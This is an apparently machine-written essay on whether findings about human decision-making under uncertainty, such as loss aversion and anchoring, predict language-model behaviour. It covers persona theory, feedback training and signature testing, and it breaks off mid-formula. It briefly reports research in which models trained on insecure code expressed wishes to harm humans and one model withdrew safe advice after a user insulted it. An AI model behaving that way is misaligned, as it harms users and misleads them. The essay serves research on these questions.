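# From Human Behaviour under Uncertainty to Predictions about Language Models

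## What is being carried over from people to language models?

Psychologists and economists have spent more than half a century measuring how people choose, judge and learn when they do not know what will happen. Since about 2022, researchers have given the same tests to language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and used the human results to predict what the models will do. Using a finding about people in this way is a *transfer*.

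Most people turn down a coin flip that wins them $100 on heads and costs them $50 on tails, because they weigh losses more heavily than gains. A typical transfer to language models is the inference that, because a model learned from what people write, it will be too cautious when it advises an investor.

Predicting that a language model will refuse the coin flip because people do relies on three claims. The first is that people refuse it. The second is that they refuse because of *loss aversion*, which means giving a loss more weight than a gain of the same size. The third is that whatever produces loss aversion in people, or something with the same effect, is also present in the model. Any of these can be false while the others are true. People might refuse because they prefer to leave things as they are. Or the model might be cautious because the company that built it rewarded cautious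 financial advice. The prediction would then be right by luck, and would probably be wrong for a different kind of gamble.

### Risk, ambiguity and what counts as a bias

Uncertainty covers every case of not knowing what will happen. The probabilities are known under *risk*, as with a fair coin, and unknown under *ambiguity*, as with the chance that a new company survives five years. Bradley, in *Decision Theory*, warns that authors draw these lines in different places, and keeps "ambiguity" for cases where the decision maker is partly ignorant of the probabilities. Most investing involves ambiguity in this sense, whereas the coin flip is pure risk. Experiments with Ellsberg's urns showed that people treat unknown odds differently from known ones, so applying the coin-flip finding to investing already extends it to a different kind of uncertainty, even before it is applied to a model.

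To call an adviser *too* cautious one also needs a standard, and the usual one is expected utility. Each possible outcome x gets a number u(x) for how good it would be, each number is multiplied by the probability p of its outcome, and the products are added up:

EU = p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + …

The rational choice is the option with the highest total. If utility is just money, the flip is worth ½ × 100 − ½ × 50 = $25, and one should take it. But an extra dollar usually matters less to someone who already has many, and a utility curve that flattens as wealth grows makes some caution reasonable. If utility is the logarithm of wealth W, a common textbook choice, the flip is worth taking whenever (W + 100)(W − 50) is greater than W². This is true for any wealth above $100, so nearly every investor should accept.

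A more sharply curved utility function could justify refusing a small favourable bet, but it would also require refusing some extremely favourable ones. The economist Matthew Rabin showed in 2000 that an expected-utility maximiser who turns down an even chance of winning $11 or losing $10, at every level of wealth, must also turn down any even bet that could lose $100, however large the prize. Psychologists therefore look for another explanation when people refuse small favourable bets.

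Stefánsson notes in *The Economics and Philosophy of Risk* that economists use expected utility to explain and predict choices as well as to prescribe them. It describes choices poorly, since typical people do not conform to it, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*. But it still serves as a standard, and a *bias* in choice usually means a systematic departure from it. One refused gamble is rarely enough to show a bias, but a pattern of choices can be, for instance when somebody chooses differently between the same outcomes after the wording changes.

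### The human findings

The largest body of work concerns choices between gambles. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky found in 1979 that people give too much weight to certainty and that their willingness to take risks changes when a problem involves losses instead of gains. In their account, *prospect theory*, people value outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point and distort the probabilities.

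In other experiments, people estimate probabilities directly. In the best-known one, people read that Linda is outspoken, bright and politically active, and many judge her more likely to be both a bank teller and an active feminist than to be a bank teller. This cannot be right, since every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Judgements that together break the rules of probability are called *incoherent*.

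Research on confidence compares how sure people say they are with how often they are right. Someone who is right 90 per cent of the time when they say they are 90 per cent sure has good *calibration*.

In studies of learning from feedback, people choose repeatedly between options whose payoffs they must discover, like a gambler facing two unfamiliar slot machines. They must balance playing the machine that looks better against learning more about the other one. The last topic is whether deliberation helps. If 5 machines take 5 minutes to make 5 widgets, how long do 100 machines take to make 100 widgets? The first answer that comes to mind is 100 minutes, but a moment's thought gives the correct answer of 5 minutes.

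### How a language model produces an answer

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities for what comes next. Software picks one token (this is *sampling*), adds it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text, until the answer is complete. A setting called temperature controls how far the picking favours the likeliest token. If zᵢ is the score of token i and T is the temperature, then

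pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T).

Suppose that at a temperature of T = 1, a model facing the coin flip gives "reject" a probability of 60 per cent and "accept" 40 per cent. At T = 0.5 the split becomes 69 to 31, and as T approaches 0 the probability of "reject" approaches 100 per cent. The same model can therefore look like a divided population or like a single person who never gambles, depending on the temperature.

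The scores come from training. In *pretraining*, developers train the model to predict the next token across a very large body of text, including a lot of human writing about risk and many psychology textbooks. In *post-training*, they train it further on example conversations and on ratings of its answers, until it behaves like an assistant. Caution about losses could enter at either stage.

Many models also write out their reasoning before they answer, which is called *chain of thought*. Each new token depends on all the text before it, so the written steps influence the answer. If a model has just worked out that the flip is worth $25 on average, the text it continues includes that calculation as well as the user's prompt.

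### How secure are the human findings?

A prediction carried over from people to a model cannot be more reliable than the finding about people it starts from. Someone who is 80 per cent sure that people refuse the flip, 80 per cent sure why they refuse it if they do, and 80 per cent sure that this reason carries over to the model should be only about 51 per cent sure that all three claims are true.

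We can be fairly sure of the human evidence for prospect theory in general. In *Replicating patterns of prospect theory for decision under risk*, Ruggeri, Alí and colleagues (2020) gave 17 of Kahneman and Tversky's 20 original problems to 4,098 people in 19 countries and 13 languages, changing only the currencies and amounts. They replicated the original result for 94 per cent of the problems, and for 12 of the 13 comparisons between problems on which the theory is based. However, 77 per cent of the effects measured in individual countries were smaller than in 1979. The least robust was the reflection effect, in which people avoid risk over gains and seek it over losses. Prospect theory could account for 91 per cent of the choices and expected utility for about 44 per cent, although this comparison slightly favours prospect theory because any choice that fits expected utility also fits prospect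 theory.

None of this tests the coin flip. The psychologist Eldad Yechiam, quoted in *Kahneman and Tversky's "debatable" loss aversion assumption*, a post on Jason Collins's blog, observes that Kahneman and Tversky's 1979 paper took loss aversion as an established fact and reported no experiment to support it. A successful replication of that paper therefore adds no evidence for loss aversion.

Loss aversion is disputed in people too. Gal and Rucker (2017), in *The Loss of Loss Aversion*, reviewed the evidence and concluded that losses do not, on balance, tend to have more impact than gains. Simonson and Kivetz (2018), in *Bringing (Contingent) Loss Aversion Down to Earth*, thought this conclusion overstated but the overall message worthwhile. The most direct reply came from Mrkva, Johnson and colleagues (2019), in *Moderating Loss Aversion*, who had survey answers from thousands of US households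 about the same coin flip, presented as an investment. Only 25 per cent of respondents would take it, and only 22 per cent of millionaires, for whom $50 is a small sum.

Both sides report their results as a number λ, which is roughly how many dollars a person must stand to win for each dollar they might lose to accept a 50/50 bet. A person with λ = 2 would be indifferent to the $100/$50 flip, and Mrkva and colleagues found a median λ of 2.

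Zeif and Yechiam (2022), in *Loss aversion (simply) does not materialize for smaller losses*, suspected that the questionnaire's design had produced the original result. It offered coin flips with a gain of $100 and a loss of $10, $25, $50 or $100, in that order. No loss was bigger than the gain, and a respondent who ranked the offers and accepted the better half would refuse the flip with the $50 loss. They calculated that even someone answering at random would average a λ of about 3.5. Online participants given the original list reproduced the original median of 2. When the losses instead ranged from $25 to $175 in shuffled order, the median fell to 1.43, which means that the typical participant now accepted the $100/$50 flip. Whether most people refuse that flip seems to depend on which other flips they see with it.

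Participants in that study were still loss averse at stakes of $100, and only a third would risk $100 to win $100. They showed no loss aversion at $6, where 69 per cent took the even bet when real money was involved.

Meta-analyses disagree about the size of the effect. *Meta-analysis of Empirical Estimates of Loss Aversion* (Brown, Imai and colleagues, 2024) combined 607 estimates from 150 articles and found a mean λ of 1.955, at which people would be almost indifferent to the flip. An earlier, narrower analysis by Walasek, Mullett and Stewart, described by Zeif and Yechiam, estimated λ at 1.31 and found significant loss aversion in only six of 19 studies. On this evidence, people do weigh losses more heavily than gains once around $100 is at stake, but it is much less certain than usually suggested that they would refuse this particular flip.

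The reason for the refusals is even less settled. Mrkva and colleagues list several explanations, including emotion, feelings of ownership, attachment to the status quo and a habit of thinking about losses before gains. Which of them is right matters a lot for a transfer to language models. Prompting people to consider gains first reduces their loss aversion, and researchers could try the same on a model's chain of thought. If the cause is emotion, it is much harder to say what to look for in a model.

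### From GPT-3 to machine psychology

*Using cognitive psychology to understand GPT-3* (Binz and Schulz, 2022; published in the journal PNAS in 2023) was the first broad attempt to test a language model as a psychologist would test a person. Binz and Schulz began with 12 classic written problems, including the Linda problem. GPT-3, OpenAI's large model at the time, got six right, and its other six answers were mistakes that people commonly make.

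This result was weaker than it looked. The problems are famous, so they may well have been in GPT-3's training data. Small changes to them also produced answers no person would give. In one problem, 15 per cent of a city's cabs are blue and the other 85 per cent are green. When asked for the probability that a cab in an accident was *black*, GPT-3 answered 20 per cent.

Binz and Schulz therefore moved on to tasks newly generated by a program. Over more than 13,000 pairs of gambles, GPT-3 chose better than chance but worse than people. It showed three of the six biases that Kahneman and Tversky had described: a preference for certainty, sensitivity to framing and overweighting of small probabilities. In a slot-machine task it lost less to bad choices than people did, but it reached that better score by a different process. It showed no sign of the human strategy of trying the less familiar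 option more often when many rounds remain. The results on deliberation were mixed. GPT-3 gave the tempting wrong answer to all three widget-type puzzles, but in a game of repeated two-stage choices it behaved like a planner who reasons about where each move leads.

Follow-up work on GPT-3 had similarly mixed results. *Cognitive Effects in Large Language Models* (2023) reported priming and several effects of number size, but no anchoring, in which an arbitrary starting number influences people's estimates. The approach was spreading by then, and it became known as "machine psychology". Kundu and Goswami (2025), in *AI Through the Human Lens*, even used a clinical test in which the subject makes up stories about ambiguous pictures. Some later papers overlook earlier work. Kundu and Goswami write that Binz and Schulz did not address framing, and Payne (2025), in *An Analysis of AI Decision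 Under Risk*, presents its experiments as the first to try prospect theory on language models, although Binz and Schulz had already done both.

Payne's results bear on the cautious adviser. Payne gave five models newly written scenarios whose options all had the same expected value. In a scenario about a business merger, no model ever chose the riskiest option, and the models chose the safe one about equally often whether the story was about gains (62 per cent) or losses (66 per cent). This is a kind of caution, but loss aversion explains it poorly because the choices hardly changed between gains and losses. The caution was not excessive either, since choosing the safe option did not lower the expected value.

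Shah and Varma (2025), in *The potential – and the pitfalls*, mostly discuss the opposite direction, from models to people, and think it can work for prediction if the two perform alike. Their doubts also apply to transfers from people to models. Any comparison needs a rule for matching a model's output to a human measurement, and the two are often very different kinds of quantity, such as a token's probability and the time a person takes to read a word. Models also learn from the pooled writing of very many people, so their answers may not show the spread found among individuals. And companies rarely disclose how they tune their commercial models, so an outsider who finds a model cautious has little means of telling whether the caution came from human text or from post-training.

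## Why might a finding about people hold for a language model?

A model might advise against the coin flip for several reasons. It might be imitating the people whose writing it was trained on. It might face a problem similar to the one people face and have developed the same shortcut independently. Or the people who rated its answers during post-training might have preferred cautious ones. These explanations support different predictions, so anyone who applies a human finding to a model needs to know which one they are relying on.

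### Imitating a character

Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), who work at Anthropic, the company that makes the model Claude, give a detailed account of imitation in *The Persona Selection Model*. They propose that a model learns to simulate many characters, or personas, during pretraining, because predicting a story or a forum argument requires predicting what the people in it would write next. In their theory, post-training then refines one of these characters, the helpful "Assistant", and users mostly interact with that character.

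The theory treats each post-training example as evidence about who the Assistant is. By Bayes' rule,

P(character | reply) ∝ P(reply | character) × P(character),

so training on a reply should make the Assistant more like the characters who would give it. Suppose that 1 per cent of plausible characters are malicious, and that malicious ones are 20 times as likely to slip a security hole into a program. Seeing such a hole should raise the probability of malice to about 17 per cent.

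Several experiments fit this pattern. Models trained to write insecure code began to express a wish to harm humans. This did not happen when the training prompts explicitly asked for insecure code, presumably because obeying a request is not a sign of bad character. In another experiment, training on archaic bird names led a model to write that the United States had 38 states, as it did in the 1880s.

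Research on models' internal activations also supports the theory. Researchers have found activation patterns that correspond to traits such as sycophancy. These patterns are active when a model reads about people with the trait, and adding them to the model's activations (*steering*) makes the Assistant show it. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) found that trait patterns from early in pretraining still steer the finished model. However, Marks and colleagues warn that patterns left over from pretraining may be easier to interpret than new ones, which would bias this evidence towards them.

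If the theory is right, it makes sense to reason about the Assistant as we would about a person, but not about the network that produces it. We can predict what Hamlet will do from his personality without thinking that the book has one. To predict the answer to the coin flip, we would ask what a knowledgeable and conscientious adviser would say, but that answer would not show that the network dreads losses.

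Some human findings may not carry over to the Assistant, because experiments usually report what the average participant does and the Assistant may not resemble that person. *Story Imprinting* (2026) describes models that learned from short stories about human characters with odd habits, such as talking about bees when told not to do something. In ordinary conversations afterwards, the Assistant showed the habits of helpful characters about 50 per cent of the time and those of dismissive characters about 10 per cent of the time. In stories that were otherwise the same, characters from elite universities passed on their habits 50 per cent of the time, compared with 22 per cent for characters from other universities. If imitation explains a model's caution, studies of professional advisers may therefore predict that caution better than surveys of the public.

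The same experiments are also hard to explain with the persona theory, because the stories contained no direct evidence about the Assistant and talking about bees is not typical of any recognisable kind of person. *Story Imprinting* suggests a looser process, in which a habit spreads between situations that the model represents in similar ways.

Imitation should reproduce what people often put in writing, such as common arguments about losses or the tone of financial advice. The model's behaviour should also vary with the character it plays, so a model playing a reckless gambler should accept the flip. There is less reason to expect a match in behaviour that people rarely write down, such as how their choices shift from one round of a learning experiment to the next. Consistent with this, in *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (2026), instructing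 models to act as human participants made their behaviour hardly any more human.

### Errors that people would not make

Some models that can solve much harder mathematics have stated that 9.11 is larger than 9.9. Others have miscounted the r's in "strawberry". When asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, Claude Haiku 4.5 worked out that it does, answered that it does not, and then apologised and corrected its answer.

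Marks and colleagues attribute such errors to the network's limited abilities. A novelist whose character says that water boils at 50°C is still writing a character, whether the novelist wanted the character to be wrong or didn't know any better.

The trouble is that this could explain away any counterexample. Humanlike behaviour would confirm the theory, and everything else would be a failed simulation. A formula in *R²A* (2026) makes the problem easier to see. For a task x and an instruction p about which character to play, the probability of a response τ is

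π(τ | x, p) = ∫ q(z | x, p) P(τ | x, z) dz.

Here q is the probability of selecting character z, and P is the probability of the response once the network is playing z. An experimenter sees only the responses, so without a separate measure of P, they can always attribute a strange answer to poor execution of the character.

We can partly check whether an error comes from the network's limited abilities or from the character it plays. If the network cannot do a task, it should fail whichever character it plays, and the error should go away once its abilities improve. Letter-counting errors have fitted this pattern. In *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* (2026), the accuracy of six models rose from 80.3 per cent without reasoning to 99.3 per cent with it. Limited ability is a less likely explanation for ranking 9.11 above 9.9, since a network that can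 do advanced mathematics can presumably compare two decimals. Perhaps it learned the error from software versions, where 9.11 does come after 9.9, but that would explain the error by patterns in text, without needing a character.

A LessWrong commenter on *The persona selection model* raised a similar objection to the theory's successes. The commenter argued that most people who write insecure code are careless, not malicious, so the theory's supporters could also have counted a model that stayed benign as confirmation. One of the paper's authors replied that the training examples contained blatant security holes that nobody had asked for, and that the theory predicts only that malice will increase, as in the rise from 1 to 17 per cent above. The commenter conceded that the bird names were harder to explain away but still wanted predictions made in advance, which seems fair. The objection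 is strongest where the theory explains single errors after the fact, and the "failed simulation" defence should count for little until someone has separately measured the ability in question.

Marks and colleagues do not know how much of a model's behaviour the Assistant accounts for. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished user message in which a coin flip would decide between a probability puzzle (heads) and a program for poisoning a city's water supply (tails). The network continued the message with "heads" 88 per cent of the time and "tails" 1 per cent. Across many such pairs of tasks, the version from before post-training usually gave both outcomes about equal probability. Either the Assistant's preferences had influenced text that was not its own, or the network had acquired preferences apart from any character. Marks and colleagues also think that heavier post-training could make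 models less like personas, although they did not notice this happening in 2025. The essay *I’m Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety* is more pessimistic and calls persona theory an incomplete account of AI both now and in future.

### Finding the same shortcut separately

Sharks and dolphins evolved similar shapes independently because both need to swim fast. People and models might likewise share a bias because they face the same problem with the same limits.

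For human thought, Lieder and Griffiths (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis*, develop this idea under the name *resource rationality*. They ask which way of thinking makes the best use of limited time and computing power. In symbols, a person should choose the strategy h that maximises

E[u(result of h)] − cost(h).

A strategy that leaves some error can be the best one if removing the error would take too much effort.

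*Pause before action* describes an explanation of anchoring in which people start from the anchor and repeatedly consider small changes, which they accept more readily if the new value is more plausible. As a simplified example, suppose the right answer is 100 units from the anchor and each step closes a tenth of the remaining gap. If a step is worth the effort only when it reduces the error by more than 2 units, a person should stop after 16 steps, still 18.5 units short. If steps take less effort, so that a reduction of more than half a unit is enough, the person should continue until the gap is below 5. People should therefore be less biased when thinking takes less effort.

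The evidence for this prediction is mixed, even in people. *Anchoring and Sleep Inertia* cites an experiment in which mentally depleted participants adjusted less, but found no extra anchoring in people just woken at night. In *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, Kraishan (2026) counted the reasoning tokens models used for each answer and found that biases did not reliably shrink as the count rose. Too little computation while answering is therefore a poor explanation for the biases in that study.

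Models and people might still share some other limit. Wu, Guo and Yiu (2026), in *Bias by Necessity*, propose that it is having to process information in order. Each token in a language model draws on earlier tokens through *attention*, a set of weights that add up to 1, and cannot draw on later ones. The first token can influence all the others, while the last influences none of those before it. Wu and colleagues define the "privilege" of position j as all the attention it receives:

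Φ(j) = Σ_ℓ Σ_{i≥j} E[A_ij^(ℓ)],

where A_ij^(ℓ) is the attention that position i pays to position j in layer ℓ of the network. With three tokens, one layer and evenly spread attention, the privileges are 1.83, 0.83 and 0.33. Wu and colleagues conclude that anchoring, order effects and *primacy*, the extra influence of early information, are mathematically unavoidable.

Their proofs show much less than this. The lemma that privilege always falls with position leaves out a term for any difference in how much attention later tokens give the two positions. Suppose token 2 puts 0.9 of its attention on itself and 0.1 on token 1, and token 3 puts 0.9 on token 2 and 0.1 on itself. Token 2 then receives 1.8 and token 1 only 1.1. The primacy theorem assumes that the output depends on position, and it counts any effect of order as primacy, even one that favours the last item. The anchoring theorem would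 show at most that an earlier number influences the estimate, not that it pulls the estimate towards itself.

The third theorem concerns how much computation it takes to remove order effects by averaging a model's answers over every possible order. Eight items have 40,320 orders, so exact averaging is impractical. But by the paper's formula, averaging over 2,500 random orders reduces the expected error to 0.01 in the worst case.

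Xue, Wilson and Xiong (2026), in *Counting on Thinking*, measured order effects directly. They showed seven models a series of letters, one per turn, and asked which of two letters had appeared more often. When the models answered immediately, the last letters had by far the most influence, and the first letters had only slightly more than the middle ones. When the models reasoned first, all positions had nearly equal influence. So processing information in order does not force a model to favour what came early. Reasoning removed most of the bias here by letting the models recount the letters.

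Wu and colleagues also ran two experiments on people. In the first, with 289 participants, an anchor had more effect when it came before the background information than after it. This is reasonable evidence for an order effect in people, but not for the theory's numerical prediction of a difference of 0.35 to 0.55 standard deviations. The paper reports 0.52, but its own means and standard deviations give about 0.79, which is above that range. Little of the prediction comes from language models, either. The value fitted to them gives only 0.05, and the rest comes from a scaling constant taken from earlier studies of anchoring in people.

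In the second experiment, with 175 participants, the order effect grew when people had to remember a six-digit number. The paper also reports that people with better working memory showed smaller order effects (a correlation of −0.38). But each participant saw the anchor in only one position, so the experiment could not measure the individual order effects that this correlation requires.

There is a deeper reason to doubt that the problem is shared. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *Embers of autoregression*, also explain a system by the problem that shaped it, and Griffiths is an author of both that paper and *Resource-rational analysis*. But the main problem that shaped a language model was predicting the next word of internet text, which is not what shaped human minds. By Bayes' rule,

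P(output | input) ∝ P(input | output) × P(output).

Only one output fits a given input when decoding a cipher, so how common that output is should not matter. But if a model estimates the fit imprecisely, it will tend to produce common text. For example, GPT-4 wrote "changed" instead of "chanted" when it decoded a sentence about names that "were chanted for security reasons".

McCoy and colleagues tested five models on 11 tasks. In one test, GPT-4 had to decode a cipher that moves each letter 13 places along the alphabet, which web forums often use to hide spoilers. It was correct 51 per cent of the time when the answer was a likely sentence, and 13 per cent when it was an unlikely one. GPT-4 also managed shifts of 1 and 3, which are common too, but got less than 3 per cent right on every other shift, although the procedure is the same. Reasoning step by step raised its accuracy but did not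 remove the pattern. These models are now old, and McCoy and colleagues acknowledge that they did not give people the same tests. People also find likely sentences easier to process, but someone who had mastered a shift of 13 would probably not fail at a shift of 12.

Other evidence suggests that people and models find some of the same problems hard. In *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026), a study of 42 models, people did better on the everyday reasoning questions that models were more certain about. Human accuracy rose by about 5 percentage points for each standard deviation of model certainty, and controlling for how common the wording was made almost no difference. This could be because people and models face the same problem, but models might also have learned from human text which inferences people find easy. *CogBias* (2026) attributes models' biases to correlations in their training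 data, and human shortcuts to limited resources. It offers this distinction as a caution about terminology and does not test it.

A finding should carry over on this ground only if people and the model face the same problem and have the same limit. Order effects could plausibly carry over, although their direction may differ. Effects of tiredness, or of a working memory that holds about four items, are unlikely to. Loss aversion also seems unlikely to, because a person who loses $50 has less to live on, while a model that advises on the bet loses nothing.

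### What raters reward

In a common form of post-training, people compare pairs of answers, and developers fit a score r to their preferences:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B))).

Developers then train the model towards high-scoring answers, with a penalty of strength β for moving too far from its earlier behaviour. Ideally, this multiplies the probability of each answer by exp(r/β), where r is the answer's score, before rescaling so that the probabilities add up to 1. Training can therefore turn a mild preference among raters into a nearly fixed habit in the model. For example, if raters prefer cautious investment advice 60 per cent of the time and the model originally gave it half the time, then with β = 0.1 the trained model will give it 98 per cent of the time.

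The model's habit would reflect what people like to hear from an adviser, which may differ from what they would do themselves. A rater who would take the coin flip might still prefer an adviser who warns against it. The relevant human research would then be on how people judge advice, such as whether they trust confident speakers or favour those who agree with them. Research on how people gamble themselves would predict the model's answer only by coincidence.

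Developers do train models to respond in a particular manner. Anthropic's *The persona selection model*, a summary for general readers, says that the company trains Claude to respond warmly and empathetically, but that humanlike behaviour seems to be the default even without such training. Showing that ratings caused a particular bias is harder. In the *Story Imprinting* experiments, Kimi-K2.6 sometimes withdrew safe advice after a user insulted it, even without training on the stories, apparently because it took the insult as a rejection of the advice. Raters who like agreement could have encouraged this, but the experiments did not trace it to them. Training on preferences can also weaken a trait. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* found that post-training suppressed the persona directions it studied mainly at the stage that uses pairs of preferred and rejected answers.

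Ratings and imitation may also work together. The essay *Are we aligning the model or just its mask*, which argues from the persona theory and reports no experiments, treats training techniques as ways of shaping which persona the model adopts. On this view, raters who reward cautious financial advice would select a cautious character, and the model would base that character's other traits on training text about cautious people. It might then also become careful about medicine or travel, even if no rater saw an answer on those subjects.

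To tell these explanations apart, researchers would need more than a model's reply to one coin flip. They would have to change one possible cause at a time, for instance by comparing the same model before and after each stage of training.

| Source of the resemblance | What should match | What should not match | Observation that would single it out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | Attitudes and arguments that people often write down, as the model's character would express them | Behaviour that leaves little trace in text | The bias exists before post-training and changes when developers change what the training text shows people doing |
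| Shared problem | Shortcuts that suit a limit both have, such as taking in information in order | Effects of limits or stakes that only people have, such as tiredness or losing one's savings | The bias appears in a model that never saw human examples of it, and shrinks when researchers relax the limit |
| Human feedback | What people like in an adviser | What people choose for themselves, where the two differ | The bias appears only after training on ratings, and reverses when raters reward the opposite |

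## What would show a shared mechanism?

Suppose a person and a language model both turn down a coin flip that wins $100 or loses $50. The person might give a lost dollar two and a half times the weight of a gained one, while the model might refuse any bet that could lose more than $40. If the gain rises to $200, the person should accept, since $200 is more than 2.5 × $50, but the model should still refuse. If the flip instead wins $60 or loses $30, the person should refuse and the model should accept.

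Taylor, Bastos and colleagues (2022), in *The signature-testing approach to mapping biological and artificial intelligences*, call this a many-to-one problem, in which many different processes can produce the same behaviour. Similar answers are a *surface match*, whatever produces them. A *mechanism* is the process inside a system that produces its answers, described in enough detail to say what would change them. Here the mechanisms are a weight of 2.5 and a limit of $40, and anyone who knew them could predict the answers to untried flips.

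### Problem, procedure and physical parts

The vision scientist David Marr argued in 1982 that one can explain an information-processing system at three levels: the problem it solves, the procedure it uses, and the physical parts that carry out the procedure. For example, if the problem is to add 47 and 38, one procedure is to add the units, carry the one and add the tens. A child with a pencil can do this, and so can a mechanical adding machine. Someone who had memorised the sum of every pair of two-digit numbers would solve the same problem by a different procedure.

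Shah and Varma place the difference in architecture between brains and language models mainly at the physical level, since brains consist of neurons and models run on silicon. Functionalist philosophers, following Hilary Putnam's work in the 1960s, hold that a physical difference does not settle whether two systems share a procedure. On their view, a step in addition counts as carrying the one because of its role in the calculation, whether it is done with pencil marks or brass wheels.

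Whether findings about people can predict how models behave depends mostly on whether the two use the same procedure. If they share only the problem, we can expect both to do well where good answers are easy to find, but we cannot predict their mistakes. A shared procedure lets us predict mistakes too. For example, a child who forgets to carry when adding 47 and 38 will get 75, whereas a wrong entry in a memorised table could be any number.

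Functionalism shows only that a shared procedure is possible. *Why Linguistics Will Thrive in the 21st Century* (2023), a paper on language models as theories of the human mind, uses the same idea to argue for caution. Because very different systems can behave alike, a model's success supports it as a theory of human thought only if there are other reasons to find it plausible. The paper claims that a failure, however, proves that this particular model is not an appropriate theory.

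The point about success seems right, but a model can also fail for reasons unrelated to the ability being tested. According to *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024), asking a model outright whether a sentence is grammatical can underestimate its grasp of grammar, because the question makes extra demands. Most researchers therefore use pairs of sentences that differ in one respect, such as "the keys are" and "the keys is", and compare the probabilities the model gives to the critical word.

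### Testing for signatures

Researchers who study animals have dealt with the many-to-one problem for much longer. Taylor and colleagues think these researchers have relied too much on *success testing*, which asks whether an animal can solve a problem. They recommend *signature testing*, which looks for characteristic errors, biases and limits. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methods in Comparative Cognition* counts any pattern that narrows the possible explanations as a signature. The most useful signatures are those that only one of the competing mechanisms predicts.

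Errors are informative because there are usually many ways to be wrong. By Bayes' rule,

odds of a shared procedure after a match = odds before × P(match | shared) / P(match | not shared).

Suppose a question has ten possible answers, one of them correct. Two competent systems will both give the correct answer however they work, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1 and the match is almost no evidence of a shared procedure. Now suppose they give the same wrong answer. If a system with an unrelated procedure would make that error one time in nine, and one with the same procedure always would, the match raises the odds of a shared procedure ninefold. Three independent matches of this kind would raise them 729-fold. For language models, this calculation overstates the evidence, because a model can learn a typical human error from text without sharing the procedure that causes it in people.

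Bastos and Taylor (2020), in *Kea show three signatures of domain-general statistical inference*, tested how kea, a New Zealand parrot, deal with uncertainty. Two jars held a mix of black tokens, which earned a reward, and orange tokens, which did not. A bird watched an experimenter take one token from each jar, hiding each in a closed hand, and then chose a hand. A bird that understands sampling should choose the hand that drew from the jar with the higher proportion of black tokens.

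The token counts in the jars ruled out simpler rules. In one condition, both jars held 20 black tokens, with 100 orange ones in one jar and 4 in the other, so choosing the jar with more black tokens would not help. In a second condition, both held 63 orange tokens, with 57 black ones in one jar and 3 in the other, so avoiding the jar with more orange tokens would not help either. Capuchin monkeys fail the second condition. Four of the six kea beat chance in the first condition and all six did in the second, within their first 20 trials.

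Two further experiments tested for other patterns seen in human infants. When a barrier kept the experimenter from reaching the lower half of each jar, five of the six birds considered only the upper half in both conditions. In the other experiment, three of the six preferred an experimenter who had earlier picked out black tokens from a jar of mostly orange ones.

Bastos and Taylor later realised that tokens might have been visible between the experimenter's fingers. They checked the video recordings and found 10 doubtful trials among the 432 in which both hands were clearly visible (*Addendum*, 2020). Correcting for these did not change their conclusions. They also ran a new control with equal proportions in both jars, in which the experimenter always took a black token from one jar and an orange one from the other. No bird performed above chance, so the kea were probably not reading the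 experimenter's posture or breathing.

Even this careful design does not rule out the possibility that the birds subtracted the number of orange tokens from the number of black ones and chose the jar with the larger result. A bird using this rule would have passed every condition with unequal jars, including those with the barrier. To separate this rule from the use of proportions, one could offer a choice between a jar with 6 black and 2 orange tokens and one with 30 black and 20 orange. The first has the higher proportion of black tokens (75 per cent against 60), but the second has the larger difference (10 against 4).

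Razavi argues in *Old ideas, new twist* that signature testing is less new than it sounds, because some of the better studies of animal minds already narrowed down the explanations in this way. Razavi also doubts that it can overcome the stronger version of the many-to-one problem. We can always invent another process that would produce any finite list of signatures, but this is a problem for prediction only if that process would lead to a different result in the case we care about. For example, the subtraction rule would mislead us about the jars with 8 and 50 tokens, but not about the jars that Bastos and Taylor used.

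A more practical danger is that researchers rule out one simple explanation and jump to the humanlike one, which Taylor and colleagues call the "not-A-then-B error". *Unlimited Associative Learning as a Null Hypothesis* argues that a powerful form of learning by association could explain how animals pass standard tests of causal reasoning, even though the tests rule out simple associations. With language models, researchers most often try to rule out memorisation. A model that solves problems it cannot have memorised might be reasoning as people do, or in one of many other ways.

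Biases shared with humans are also weaker evidence of a shared mechanism in language models than in animals. *Comparative Cognition Research Demonstrates the Similarity between Humans and Other Animals* suggests that biases found in both people and animals come from basic mechanisms that evolved long ago. This is plausible because related species often inherit the same mechanism from a common ancestor, but language models and humans have no common ancestor.

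### Why infer from people when one can test the model?

Biologists face a similar problem when they use animals to predict what a substance will do to people. *Models and mechanisms* explains that they need to know how such an inference can work when animals and people differ in relevant ways, and how to tell whether an animal is suitable when they have limited information about people.

The second question leads to what the philosopher Daniel Steel calls the *extrapolator's circle*. To know that rats are a good guide to people, we seem to need to know already how the substance affects people, in which case we would not need to study the rats.

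Steel's solution is *comparative process tracing*. Trott's *Escaping the extrapolator's circle* illustrates it with aflatoxins, poisons produced by mould. They cause liver cancer in rats, but researchers found no such effect in mice. People exposed to aflatoxins also get more liver cancer, but many of those people had hepatitis B, which causes it too, and a controlled trial would be unethical. Researchers therefore compared how the three species process the poisons. The first stage is similar in all three, but in the second, mice detoxify the poisons very effectively, while rats and people do not. This makes rats a better guide than mice to how aflatoxins affect people.

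The researchers did not need to trace the whole process in people. Steel advises comparing the stages where important differences are most likely, preferably a late stage that any effect must pass through. If the poison's effect reaches that stage in people as it does in rats, no earlier difference blocked it.

Khosrowi (2019), in *Extrapolation of causal effects*, objects that this worked because people had already been exposed to aflatoxins and had already developed cancer. Predicting the effect of something that nobody has tried is much harder. Suppose free bed nets reduced malaria in one region, and we want to know whether they would do the same in another region where people might use them for fishing. If nobody there has ever had a net, we could not learn from the region's statistics how people would use one. Khosrowi suggests testing parts of the process separately, for example by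 trying the nets' insecticide on local mosquitoes and asking people what they would do with a net.

Khosrowi also distinguishes several ways in which two populations can differ. Suppose that describing an outcome as a loss makes people more cautious by an amount

effect = β + γW,

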